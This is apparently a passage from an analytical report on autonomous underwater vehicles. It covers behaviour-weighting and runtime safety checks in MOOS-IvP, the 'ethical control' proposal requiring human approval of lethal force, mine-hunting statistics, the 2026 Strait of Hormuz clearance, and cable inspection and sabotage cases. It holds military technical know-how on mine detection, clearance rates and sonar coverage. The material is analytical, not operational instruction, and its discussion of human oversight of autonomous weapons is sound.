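The vehicle stays on 090, the collision course, when avoidance is weighted below 0.5. It turns to 060 when the weight is between 0.5 and 1, and to 030 when the weight is above 1. At exactly 1, the two turns tie. MOOS-IvP gives every behaviour the same weight by default, so a planner who left the settings alone would get this tie. The manual describes the solver's choice in a tie as non-deterministic, although starting each search from the previous answer makes the choice somewhat steadier.

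The vehicle holds the collision course without any malfunction. The avoidance behaviour gives that heading a score of zero, the lowest possible, but the solver correctly chooses the heading with the highest total, so a zero makes a heading less likely to be chosen without forbidding it.

The right weight for avoidance depends on which other behaviours are running, so raising it to 2 is not a permanent solution. Suppose the planner adds a behaviour that keeps the vehicle within modem range of its support boat, with scores of 100, 50 and 0 and a weight of 1. The totals become 200, 240 and 230, so the vehicle makes only the smaller turn. If another behaviour with the same scores and weight is added, perhaps to save energy, the totals become 300, 290 and 230. The vehicle is then back on the collision course, although the avoidance weight is still 2.

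Programmers can also let a behaviour adjust its own weight, for instance by raising it as another vessel gets closer. This is sensible, but testers then have to check the balance between behaviours at every distance, as well as for every combination.

### Hard limits and runtime checks

A hard limit removes unacceptable actions before the solver compares the rest. A rule against any heading that would bring the vehicle within 200 metres of another vessel would eliminate 090 in the example, regardless of the weights. If the rule eliminated every heading, the vehicle would need a fallback, such as stopping or changing depth. MIT's obstacle-avoidance behaviour combines strict and flexible limits. It treats an inner buffer as part of the obstacle and an outer buffer as water the vehicle should preferably avoid.

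A runtime check compares the vehicle's actual state with its limits throughout the mission. In MOOS-IvP, a behaviour called OpRegion does this for time, depth, height above the seabed and area. If the vehicle breaches any limit, OpRegion triggers an all-stop. This command bypasses the weighted sum, so other behaviours cannot outweigh it.

The original OpRegion stopped the vehicle without first trying to steer it away from a boundary. The current version uses three nested boundaries. The innermost marks the planned working area. If the vehicle crosses the middle one, OpRegion gives high scores to headings that lead back, and favours a speed of 1 metre per second by default. If it crosses the outermost one, OpRegion orders the all-stop. In one of Benjamin's examples, the middle boundary is 5 metres outside the working area and the outermost is 10 metres outside.

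These checks have weaknesses. OpRegion stops the vehicle only after it has crossed the last boundary, and Benjamin shows a vehicle that fails to complete its turn in time. Stopping may also leave the vehicle in a dangerous place, such as a shipping lane. Margins of 5 and 10 metres make sense with a good GPS signal, but not for a vehicle that may have drifted more than 50 metres off its calculated track.

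A second layer of checks can catch some failures of the first. The main computer on most commercial vehicles enforces its own limits. A planner can set tighter ones in MOOS-IvP, so that the helm has a chance to correct the course before the main computer stops the vehicle. The planner can also have the helm order an all-stop when important data become too old, for example when the last known position is more than five seconds old.

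The helm itself may crash or freeze, so planners can install a standby helm with a simpler mission, such as returning to a safe place. The main helm sends a regular signal, and if the signal stops for a set time, the standby takes over permanently. Benjamin and colleagues suggest waiting at least two seconds, because a busy computer may delay the signal. A frozen main helm can recover and issue one more command before it detects the takeover and disables itself. They recommend a standby particularly for missions under ice, where stopping and surfacing is unacceptable.

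A standby helm responds to a software failure, not to a loss of contact with people. But a planner could build a lost-contact rule from other parts of MOOS-IvP. Each message from the support ship would reset a timer. If the timer ran out, it would set RETURN to "true" and send the vehicle home.

When some users logged in to a UUV remotely, their software automatically put the vehicle under manual control and halted its mission. So the developers added a setting that prevents anyone from overriding the helm while a mission is running. The setting is off by default, and they warn that it can be dangerous. With it on, operators might be unable to take control of the vehicle even when communications are working perfectly.

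### The "ethical control" proposal

Depths and boundaries are easy to write as numbers, but orders about the use of force are harder. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked for years on a method they call ethical control. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the weapons manufacturer Raytheon Missiles & Defense, describes the method.

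The method divides a mission into goals, each of which can end in success, failure or an exception. An exception means that the vehicle has violated a constraint or is about to. The orders must specify what the vehicle does next in each case. In one of the school's sample missions, a vehicle searches an area. If it succeeds, it takes an environmental sample there. If it fails, it searches a different area. If an exception occurs, it goes to meet another vehicle. One constraint is to stay either 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

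A commander can read these orders in ordinary language. Software converts them into a formal version and checks it for contradictions, missing steps and goals that the chosen vehicle cannot carry out. The orders cannot contain loops, so a mission with five goals and three possible outcomes for each has at most 243 (3⁵) sequences. People can rehearse them all before launch.

Finally, the orders require human permission for particular actions, above all for lethal force. Brutzman and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which an adversary arranges for a hospital ship to transmit a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of robots immediately attacks the ship, an act the researchers call a war crime. In the other, the robots do not fire because the orders require a person to confirm the target's identity and authorise the attack.

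The researchers have tested different parts of the proposal to different degrees:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a sequence of goals | Trials at sea with two AUVs, Phoenix in the 1990s and Aries in the 2000s |
| Checking every possible outcome of a mission | Done for Aries, but not possible with the logic used on Phoenix |
| Ethical constraints during a mission | Simulation; neither AUV had them |
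| Human permission for lethal force | Written scenarios and simulation |

The most advanced test of the ethical constraints was an eight-phase simulated rescue of a sailor who had fallen overboard. Brutzman wrote in a project summary, also titled *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, that the ideas had been demonstrated in tests and simulation and that work towards field experiments was under way. This is weak evidence for the 2020 report's conclusion that well-defined orders and secure messages let humans keep control at long distances, even when an enemy interferes with communications.

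A more basic limitation is that the formal check can show that the orders are consistent, but not that the vehicle will recognise when a constraint applies. All 243 sequences assume that the vehicle correctly reports how each goal ended. The vehicle also needs permission to fire, so it must hold its fire if nobody can reach it. This rule is clear and cautious, but it removes much of the military reason for making the weapon autonomous. Over a slow acoustic link, a person who can't check the vehicle's classification might also approve the attack on the hospital ship.

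### Reliability and obedience

A vehicle can break down without exceeding its orders, and it can exceed them while all its equipment works:

| Event | Did equipment fail? | Did the vehicle exceed its orders? |
|---|---|---|
| A leak alarm goes off and the vehicle surfaces as planned | Yes | No |
| The motor fails and a current carries the vehicle out of its area | Yes | Yes |
| Normal navigation drift takes it into a forbidden shipping lane | No | Yes |
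| The planner enters the wrong boundary and the vehicle stays inside it | No | No |

The precedent argument depends mostly on the last column, but published figures mostly concern whether a vehicle works, or even whether its manufacturer has finished it. In July 2026, for example, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributed Orca's five-year delay to repeated setbacks, according to O'Connor. In 2022 the GAO had found the programme at least three years late and $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. The delays don't show that Orca would disobey its orders, but they have left the Navy much less time at sea to find out whether it would.

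Figures for the newer XLUUVs come largely from their manufacturer. Fletcher reported Anduril's statement that its Dive-XL had completed the longest demonstration ever by a vehicle of this class. The company gives a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 km), which would take about four weeks at 3 knots. The range does not show how often the vehicle aborted a mission, strayed from its area or needed help. The Navy's project called for a further extended demonstration within four months of the contract. Australia's decision in September 2025 to buy a fleet of Ghost Sharks, also from Anduril, shows its navy's confidence in the vehicle but does not measure the vehicle's endurance or how well it follows orders.

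Brito, Smeed and Griffiths estimated in 2014, from the records of European underwater gliders, that a deep-diving glider had roughly an even chance of completing a 90-day mission. That is a poor rate for a machine that nobody can repair at sea, although a glider that ends its mission early is not necessarily lost and may be doing what its orders required. A low abort rate is also hard to interpret, because the vehicle could be dependable or its limits could be so loose that it rarely reaches them.

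A record with no failures can also be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Benjamin and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their helm had never crashed or frozen in a field exercise. Three years earlier, the developers had reported several hundred hours of experiments in the water and several thousand in simulation. Suppose the helm had run for 500 hours in the water. After *n* hours without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/*n* per hour, which here is one failure every 167 hours. A 30-day patrol lasts 720 hours, so the record could not rule out an average of four failures per patrol. The true rate may be far lower, but showing this would take many more hours without a failure.

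Cases in which a vehicle exceeded its orders are harder to count than crashes. If a vehicle's instruments placed it inside its assigned area when it was really outside, its log will show no violation. Investigators would need an independent record of its position, such as tracking data from a support ship. A vehicle that disappears may leave no log. In September 2026, Iran claimed to have captured a Dive-LD, an event that outside observers could place in several rows of the table.

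### Testing learned components

The checks described so far suit software whose rules people wrote. A learned component, such as a neural network that identifies vessels from sonar, gets its rules from training data. Testers can't predict from its code how it will classify an unfamiliar echo, and they can't try every possible echo, so they have to estimate its error rate from samples.

By the same rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a network misses fewer than one vessel in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent tests with no misses. Thousands of recordings from one harbour on one calm day would not count as independent tests, because they share the same background noise and seabed. Simulation can supply more cases, but only with the kinds of noise and vessel that its programmers thought to include. If engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat many of the tests,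 because it can improve on one kind of vessel while getting worse on another.

In the heading example, the weights would not matter if the vehicle failed to detect the other vessel. The avoidance behaviour would produce no scores, so the vehicle would stay on 090 whether the weight was 0.4 or 200. A hard limit on the distance to other vessels would fail for the same reason.

Brutzman and colleagues concluded that AI based on inference or statistical pattern recognition is, at least for now, unsuitable for the highest level of mission control, because it is unpredictable and people cannot realistically take responsibility for it. The same research group accepts that AI may suit individual tasks within a mission, where the fixed orders still specify what to do if the task fails. This helps when the vehicle can detect that a task has failed, but if a network classified a ferry as a warship with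 high confidence, the vehicle would record the task as a success.

Engineers can limit the damage by making the most important checks independent of the network. A clock can end the mission, and a pressure gauge can enforce the maximum depth. But enforcing an order to avoid ferries, or to attack only warships, requires something on board that can distinguish types of vessel.

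## Hunting and destroying mines

Mine hunting has used onboard software to tell objects apart more than any other underwater job has. An AUV searches the seabed, often out of contact, and software picks out echoes that resemble mines. People then inspect the objects that produced those echoes and decide which to blow up, so they usually discover the false alarms, but they have no comparable way to discover mines the software missed.

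### From an echo to an explosion

Navies divide the work into four steps: detection, classification, identification and neutralisation.

Detection means noticing that an object is there. The vehicle follows parallel tracks while its side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides. Each pulse adds a thin strip to a picture of the seabed. An object there appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where the sound could not reach.

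The US Navy does much of this searching with vehicles from the REMUS family. The REMUS 100 weighs about 37 kilograms, and two people can launch it from a rubber boat. The larger Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish is derived from the REMUS 600. Knifefish, built by General Dynamics, uses lower-frequency sound, which penetrates sediment better. DefenseScoop's *Navy to use underwater drones to help clear Iranian mines* quotes the company's claim that Knifefish can detect, classify and identify mines that are buried or in heavy clutter while its host ship stays outside the minefield.

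Classification means deciding whether an object is "mine-like", meaning that it resembles a mine but nobody has yet identified it. Traditionally, a sailor does this by looking through hours of sonar pictures after the vehicle returns. Automatic target recognition software marks likely candidates, either on the sailor's computer or on the vehicle during the mission. When the software runs on the vehicle, the vehicle can go back for a second look without waiting for instructions.

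Identification means establishing whether the object is a mine and, if so, what type. American doctrine requires a camera picture to confirm this, according to Spendley and Johnston in *Demining Hormuz*. The vehicle's data typically go to crews outside the minefield, who identify the object and then decide how to deal with it, as Bryan-Low explained in *How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz*.

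Neutralisation means destroying, disabling or removing the mine. Archerfish, a torpedo-shaped device about 2 metres long, carries an explosive charge to the mine and sends video back through a cable. The operator who steers it also fires the charge, which destroys Archerfish too. The Royal Navy's Defender, another ROV, fixes a charge to the mine, and its crew detonates the charge from a safe distance, according to *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026). Divers can do the same job by hand.

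Raytheon's Barracuda is a newer neutraliser that needs no cable. The company first demonstrated it untethered in mid-2025. The Navy's plans include a communications buoy, so an operator could still follow the approach and authorise the explosion. That link could fail, so Barracuda would need a rule for what to do when it loses contact. Holding fire would do little harm, because the target stays put.

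| Step | What the machine does | What a person decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Follows the tracks and records sonar pictures | The area, the spacing of the tracks and the height above the seabed | Before launch |
| Classification | May flag mine-like objects and take a second look | Which objects deserve closer inspection | Usually after recovery |
| Identification | Brings a camera or a finer sonar to the object | Whether it is a mine, and of what type | During the inspection or after recovery |
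| Neutralisation | May carry the charge | Whether to destroy the mine, and when | Just before the explosion |

With all of these neutralisers, a person approves the detonation, though public accounts rarely identify that officer. In minesweeping, by contrast, an uncrewed boat can tow equipment that imitates a ship's noise and magnetic field, and any mine that responds explodes. People choose where and when to sweep and keep other vessels away, but they don't identify each mine or approve each explosion.

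### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a vehicle surveys the approach to a harbour and records 2,000 roughly mine-sized objects. Twenty are mines, and the rest are things like rocks, oil drums and lost anchors. The software flags 90% of the mines, for 18 correct alarms. It also flags 5% of the other 1,980 objects, for 99 false alarms. Only about 15% of the 117 alarms are correct.

The harmless objects outnumber the mines by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. If *p* is the share of objects that are mines, *d* the share of mines that the software flags and *f* the share of harmless objects that it flags, the share of alarms that are mines is:

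dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Here *p* is 0.01, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. If only one object in 300 were a mine, about 6% of the same software's alarms would be correct. A test on equal numbers of mines and rocks would make the software look much better, with 95% of its alarms correct.

Engineers can make the software stricter, but it will then usually miss more mines. If a stricter setting wrongly flags only 1% of harmless objects but finds only 80% of mines, false alarms fall from 99 to about 20, and nearly half of all alarms are mines. But the software misses four mines instead of two.

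The right setting depends on how easily people can check the alarms. A crew that has recovered the vehicle can look through 117 pictures in an afternoon. If the vehicle had to send a small picture of each object by modem at 80 bits per second, sending all 117 would take more than six and a half hours, compared with about two hours for the smaller set produced by the stricter setting. A slow link therefore gives planners a reason to let the software discard more objects before anyone sees them.

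New types of mine cause a different problem, because the software may never have trained on anything like them. In 2026 the US Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its work on Project AMMO, a programme for underwater mine detection. The software could train underwater drones to identify new types of mine within days, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). That speed could help a great deal in a war, but it leaves little time to repeat the tests that a retrained network needs.

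### Repeat passes and residual risk

An obvious way to find more mines is to search again. If a second pass also finds 90% of mines, and its errors are independent of the first pass's errors, each mine has a 1% chance of escaping both. Of 20 mines, 0.2 remain on average. The crew can inspect every object that either pass flagged, or only those that both flagged:

| Search | Mines flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Mines missed | Share of alarms that are mines |
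|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 18 | 99 | 2 | 15% |
| Two passes, either flags the object | 19.8 | 193 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Two passes, both flag the object | 16.2 | 5 | 3.8 | 77% |

Inspecting everything that either pass flagged is safer, but it almost doubles the number of false alarms. It also leaves some danger after the clearance, called residual risk. If an average of 0.2 mines remain, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is still there.

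The calculation fails if both passes miss mines for the same reason. Suppose four of the 20 mines are buried too deep for the sonar to detect. Even ten passes with the same sonar would miss those four. After two passes, about 4.2 mines would remain on average, made up of the four buried mines and 0.16 mines from the other 16.

Close agreement between the passes could make this harder to notice. On average, each pass would flag 14.4 mines, and 12.96 of these would be the same ones. A planner could estimate the total using biologists' method for counting fish, which multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, giving 16 (14.4 × 14.4 / 12.96). The planner would conclude that the search had found nearly all the mines, because the method cannot count mines that neither pass could have found.

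A different kind of sonar helps more than another pass with the same one. If Knifefish's lower-frequency sound found half of the buried mines, about two would remain. Thales, a French defence company, says its latest sonar scans each object from three angles in one pass, according to Bryan-Low. That should help identify an object that is hard to recognise from one side, but it won't necessarily reveal a buried one.

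### From Umm Qasr to the newer systems

An American naval team used REMUS AUVs to search the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr in March 2003. The vehicles recorded sonar pictures, which people examined afterwards, and divers checked suspicious objects in very murky water. The Navy also brought trained dolphins. The British supply ship Sir Galahad docked with humanitarian aid on 28 March.

A Navy officer estimated that each REMUS did the work of 12 to 16 divers. The estimate is good evidence that the vehicles saved time and spared divers some dangerous work, but it does not measure what share of the mines they found. Coalition forces had captured dozens of mines on Iraqi boats before anyone could lay them, so the vehicles may have had few live mines to find.

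Official results for later American systems have been much less encouraging. The Remote Minehunting System used a vehicle that travelled just below the surface and towed a sonar. In 2015 Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, reported that the system averaged about 19 hours between mission failures, although the Navy required 75. The Navy cancelled the vehicle the next year and turned to uncrewed surface boats to tow the sonar.

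Those boats are now part of a mine-hunting package that the Navy has installed on at least four Littoral Combat Ships, three of them based in Bahrain. Spendley and Johnston, writing for Hunterbrook Media, obtained a briefing that a Navy mine-warfare director gave in 2025. Each boat needed more than four hours of maintenance before a mission and another hour and a half of calibration after launch. During an exercise off San Diego, a runaway boat headed towards Mexican waters, and its mother ship could not recover it. Cameras had failed to identify mines even in the fairly clear water off southern California. The director concluded that the Navy should learn to identify mines from detailed sonar pictures, as other navies already do.

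In several hunts, the sonar recorded no data, and the crews found out only when they analysed the mission afterwards. If nobody notices such a failure, it is worse than a low detection rate, because an unsearched strip of seabed looks the same on a chart as one with no mines.

The briefing mostly concerned surface boats and towed sonar, so it is not evidence of how reliable Kingfish or Knifefish is. But the runaway boat did leave its area, and any assessment of how well uncrewed mine hunters stay within their limits should include it.

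The Navy declared the whole package ready for initial use in 2023, according to DefenseScoop. In March 2026, when Iran was threatening to mine the Strait of Hormuz, the Pentagon's test office reported that the Navy had done no operational testing of the ships with this package in fiscal year 2025. Michigan Public's *Is the U.S. Navy ready to clear sea mines* (2026) reported that the office had too little performance data to judge whether the package was effective.

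### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran laid mines in the strait's main shipping lane. The US Navy had little conventional mine-clearing equipment nearby. It had decommissioned its only four minesweepers in the Middle East the year before, according to *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (Ceder, 2026).

In April, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, presented a war game about clearing the strait. It assumed two minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres, and sonar that covered a strip 600 metres wide. Each field would take 70 strips to cover, and each strip would take about ten hours to scan. Fourteen underwater vehicles and seven surface boats carrying sonar could scan both fields twice, a total of 280 scans, in less than six days if they never stopped. Clark concluded that the whole job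 would take a few weeks if Iran did not seriously interfere, according to Dee (2026), in *UDT 2026*.

The time estimate depends heavily on the width of the strip. *U.S. Navy Deploys Sea Robots To Sweep Hormuz Chokepoint For Mines* reproduces a Wall Street Journal passage in which the surface boats' sonar covers strips only 100 feet (30 metres) wide. At that width, covering 40 kilometres would take about 1,300 strips instead of 70. The two widths may refer to different ways of using the sonar, but the narrower one could turn an estimate of weeks into one of months.

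US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, announced the clearance on 11 April and said that underwater drones would join within days, but did not name them. The Wall Street Journal passage describes what Kingfish and Knifefish can do, but does not establish that either searched the strait. Kingfish seems more likely, because General Dynamics designed Knifefish for the Littoral Combat Ships, and the three of those ships based in Bahrain spent most of the operation elsewhere. But Knifefish can also operate from a small boat, so this is only an inference.

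The Financial Times later described a covert four-month operation carried out mostly at night. According to Israel Hayom's summary, *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026), small teams of divers and Navy SEALs worked from rubber boats while robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched with sonar. Bill Hamblet, a retired US Navy captain, said a diver would then have to swim to the mine and attach a charge, although robots carrying explosives could also do this.

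Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that the military had also hired private companies to remove or detonate the mines. None of these accounts reveals who approved each detonation, or whether contractors needed a naval officer's permission for each one, but the methods they describe suggest that a person fired most of the charges.

The three crewed Littoral Combat Ships based in Bahrain were in the Indian and Pacific oceans from at least early June. *U.S. Navy Stages for Mine Clearance as Hormuz Blockade Begins* reported that two older minesweepers, Pioneer and Chief, were on their way from Japan in April, but what they did after arriving is not public. Hamblet thought some teams might have worked from USS Miguel Keith, a large floating base.

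Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, announced on 27 August that the main lane was clear. According to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026), he credited divers, SEALs and aircraft but did not mention underwater drones. Officials told Axios, however, that the drones had systematically scanned the lane and located more than 100 suspected mines.

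#### How many mines there were

*Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) notes that Cooper gave no total. The fullest count comes from unnamed American officials in Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026), who said that the operation had swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane and that only 11 were mines. Earlier estimates varied widely. CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships* (2026) cites a March report of about a dozen mines and says that, according to the Pentagon, Iran laid more on 23 April. In June the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, put the number at about 80.

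| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March | About a dozen | Mines that Iran had reportedly laid |
| June | About 80 | Mines in the main shipping lanes, according to the IMO |
| 25 August | More than 100 | Suspected mines that underwater drones had located |
| 28 August | More than 200 | Mine-like objects swept from the main lane |
| 28 August | 11 | Actual mines among those objects |

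If the IMO was right, almost 70 mines are missing from the American count. Some may have drifted away or sunk into the seabed, or the IMO's figure may have been too high. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites only one confirmed sighting of a mine, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. It also cites analysts who found no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims.

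Eleven mines among more than 200 objects is about 5%, a lower share than in the harbour example. The software in that example would produce a similar share if about one object in 300 were a mine. But nobody outside the operation can tell how good the real search was, because the officials' figures cover only the objects it found. The figures are consistent with a search that found every mine and with one that missed half.

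#### Whether the strait is clear

President Trump said in August that the Navy had removed or detonated all the mines in the strait's international waters. Cooper's claim covered only the established shipping lanes. On the day of his announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which the US Navy directs, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes and said that surveying continued. Iran's deputy foreign minister said that only Iran knew where the mines were, but American officials had told The New York Times in April that Iran could not locate all of them.

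Iran has also claimed that mines damaged ships. Schuler reported in *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe* (2026) that CENTCOM rejected one such claim in September, about a Panama-flagged tanker, and blamed a different kind of Iranian attack. Hromadske reported in *US Navy carried out secret four-month mine-clearing operation in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that, as of early September, maritime authorities had not independently confirmed any mine strike during the war.

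By 26 October, American forces said they had helped more than 3,000 ships through the strait, according to Israel National News' *CENTCOM chief declares* (2026). This total is encouraging but doesn't prove that the main lane is free of mines. About 1,500 of the ships had crossed by late August, when the Americans were sending traffic through a southern channel near Oman. Some mines also let a set number of ships pass before they explode.

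Even if we count all 3,000 as safe passages through the same water, the risk could still be as high as one strike per 1,000 crossings, by the rule of thumb for records without failures. At the 2025 average of 138 crossings a day, that rate would mean about one strike a week.

Shipowners have to decide whether to accept this uncertainty. They and their security advisers told the Financial Times that they believed the southern route was clear but doubted that the whole strait was. Insurance had risen to as much as ten times its pre-war price, or around $10 million for a typical supertanker, though some of the risk came from missiles and drones rather than mines.

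A lane can also be mined again after it has been fully cleared. On 30 August American forces struck two launchers on Larak Island that, according to a US official, were about to fire rockets carrying mines into the strait. *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat* (Ravid, 2026) reported the attack less than a week after the President declared the mines gone.

### Mine hunting as a precedent

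Mine hunting is the longest operational test of UUVs, spanning more than twenty years from Umm Qasr to Hormuz. It supports the first step of the precedent argument, since navies send these vehicles to search dangerous water without continuous control. The evidence for the second step is weaker, because navies have published few figures on missed mines, aborted missions or vehicles that left their areas, and some of the official results are poor.

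The record contains even less evidence about letting machines attack. At Hormuz, about 95% of the mine-like objects were harmless. A machine that blew them all up would have wasted at least 189 charges, at a cost of several million dollars if each were an Archerfish. It might also have damaged a cable or a pipeline. A weapon that mistook harmless ships for warships at a similar rate would kill many civilians.

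Human approval also works unusually well in minehunting, because a mine on the seabed generally stays where it is while the crew recovers the vehicle, studies the pictures and sends a camera the next day. A ship or submarine would have moved by then.

A person who approves every explosion still can't correct every mistake. In the harbour example, that person never sees the two mines that the software misses. If the software runs on board and reports only its alarms, it in effect decides alone that the other 1,883 objects are safe to sail over. That decision is consequential even though the software never fires anything.

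Navies want to automate the remaining steps too. Mark Bock, a retired US Navy captain who now works for Thales, told Reuters that all nations were trying to build groups of machines that could search for, identify and destroy mines in one process. He said such a system "doesn't exist today".

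## Inspecting and guarding cables and pipelines

Energy and telecommunications companies use underwater vehicles to look for damage to cables and pipelines, and for places where currents have washed away the sediment around them. This is easier than mine hunting in that the owner already knows roughly where to look. Navies are now taking on similar work because they fear sabotage.

AUVs do the long, repetitive part of inspection. *LOTUSim-Energy* (2026), which presents a simulator for offshore maintenance, matches inspection tasks to suitable machines. An AUV or an uncrewed boat checks a cable's route and burial depth autonomously, but a person steers or shares control of the ROV that checks corrosion protection or removes marine growth. *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (2026) describes a similar division in current practice. AUVs and survey ships scan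 broad areas with sonar, and people steer ROVs to inspect complex structures in detail.

### How an AUV follows a cable

A pipeline on the open seabed produces a long, nearly straight sonar echo. The AUV's software fits a line to the echo and steers along it. If the line disappears, the vehicle can follow the charted route for a set distance, then go back to where it last detected the line and search from there. A multibeam sonar, which measures depth at many points across the vehicle's path, shows where the pipe has shifted or now hangs over a hollow. A camera can show cracks and corrosion, but usually only from a few metres away.

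Cables are harder to follow because they are thin and often lie under a metre or so of sediment, where a camera can't see them. A magnetometer may still detect them, because a cable's steel armour slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field and any current in the cable creates its own field. The owner can help by sending a weak alternating current through the cable at a frequency the vehicle's sensors are set to detect.

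The vehicle can also use this signal to measure burial depth. Around a long, straight cable, the field in nanotesla is about 200 times the current in amps, divided by the distance in metres. If the vehicle carries two sensors directly above the cable, one a distance *s* higher than the other, and they measure fields B₁ (lower) and B₂ (upper), the distance from the lower sensor to the cable is:

s / (B₁/B₂ − 1)

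Suppose the sensors are half a metre apart and the current is 0.15 amps. The lower sensor measures 12 nanotesla and the upper one 10, so the cable is 2.5 metres below the lower sensor. If sonar shows the seabed is 1.5 metres below that sensor, the cable is under a metre of sediment. But if the lower sensor reads 5% too high, the calculated burial depth falls to about 40 centimetres. An owner who trusted that figure might pay to rebury a cable that was already safe.

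### Finding what has changed

Software has to line up a new survey with an old one before it can compare them. Navigation drift makes raw coordinates unreliable, so it helps to match fixed features, such as pipeline joints, and measure distances from them. The software can then flag places where the cable or pipeline has moved or become exposed, or where a new object or scar has appeared on the seabed.

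The number of false alarms depends heavily on how much apparent movement the software requires before it flags a section of cable. A 100-kilometre cable contains 10,000 ten-metre sections. If each survey, after correction, places a section with a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 metres, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between two surveys is 2.8 metres. Software that flags every apparent movement of more than 5.5 metres will then flag about 500 sections that have not moved. Raising the threshold to 8.5 metres reduces that to about 27.

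Either setting would detect a cable that an anchor had dragged 30 metres sideways, but would miss a small device that someone had placed next to the cable, because the cable would not have moved. To find the device, the software would have to distinguish it from the rocks, fishing gear and rubbish that had arrived since the last survey.

An analyst usually reviews the flags after the vehicle returns and decides which ones to inspect more closely with an ROV. The owner then decides whether to send a repair ship or, if the damage looks deliberate, to call the police or the navy. A delay of a few days rarely matters for an exposed cable, but it might for a bomb with a timer.

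AUVs are also too slow to guard a long cable. Two 1,400-kilometre cables connect Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, to the mainland. At 3 knots, an AUV would take ten and a half days to travel the length of one. Docking stations on the seabed could let vehicles stay near the places that matter most. *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* reports autonomous docking and inspection at a depth of 90 metres. Earlier trials of the station took place in shallow water and relied on manual control.

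### What navies have demonstrated

Project Scylla is a British programme to launch and recover an AUV, the Iver4 900, through a submarine's standard 533-millimetre torpedo tube while the submarine is submerged and moving. Scott reported in *UK sets IOC goal for submarine AUV launch and recovery capability* that the first sea tests took place in December 2024, from an unidentified Astute-class submarine. HMS Astute launched and recovered the vehicle in the Mediterranean in May 2025.

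Recovery is impressive because the vehicle has to find a moving tube only about half a metre wide. But recovery tests docking, and no published account describes the vehicle inspecting a cable on these trips. The Royal Navy intends to use the vehicle for reconnaissance, underwater communications and "seabed warfare", which can include both protecting cables and attacking them. The Ministry of Defence planned to have the system ready for initial use in the financial year 2026–27.

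The seabed trials of 2025 were part of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. For two weeks during the exercise Talisman Sabre, teams from the three countries worked from the Australian ship Guidance in difficult winter conditions. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that they completed more than 17 successful joint missions with remotely operated vehicles, and that a command staff at sea directed a three-nation seabed warfare group for the first time. The missions are evidence that the allies can work together, but they provide little evidence about autonomy because people steered the vehicles.

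NATO began a Baltic patrol called Baltic Sentry in January 2025, with warships, patrol aircraft and some naval drones. Britain leads a related effort, Nordic Warden, which uses AI to assess the risk from individual ships, partly from the position signals they broadcast. This approach suits ships that drag anchors, but a submerged vehicle doesn't broadcast its position.

The effect of the patrols is hard to judge. MarineLink's *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026) gives figures from the analytics firm Windward for "drifting", when ships move slowly over or near cables and pipelines. Drifting fell by 5% in the Baltic in 2025, to 526 vessels, but rose by 52% in the North Sea, to 13,079. The Baltic decline is too small to attribute confidently to the patrols. Windward also counted at least 11 cables damaged or cut in the Baltic between October 2023 and the end of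 2025.

### Who damaged the cables and pipelines

When a cable breaks, the signal or power stops, so its owner knows almost at once. The owner can usually locate the break by timing a pulse that reflects off it. Investigators then check which ships were overhead at the time. This can identify a suspect within hours, but it takes far longer to establish what the crew intended and whether anyone gave them orders.

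The oil tanker Eagle S broke several cables on Christmas Day 2024. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) describes a ruling of 27 August 2026 by the Helsinki Court of Appeal. The court accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident. But when the Finnish authorities contacted the ship, its crew falsely told them both anchors were up and secured. The ship then continued for about 90 kilometres with one anchor on the seabed and cut four more cables.

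A lower court had dismissed the case in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The appeal court disagreed because the damage and its effects on power and telecommunications had occurred in Finland, and it sent the case back for trial. The three officers have left the country. The owners of Estlink 2, a power cable that was out of service for about six months, want about €105 million from them.

Another ship, the Fitburg, damaged two telecommunications cables on 31 December 2025, nearly a year after Baltic Sentry began. The ship had dragged an anchor chain and part of the anchor for about 130 kilometres. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced its captain to three and a half years in prison and its bosun, who was responsible for the anchor, to two years and ten months. Both men deny wrongdoing, and gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reported that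 the captain would appeal.

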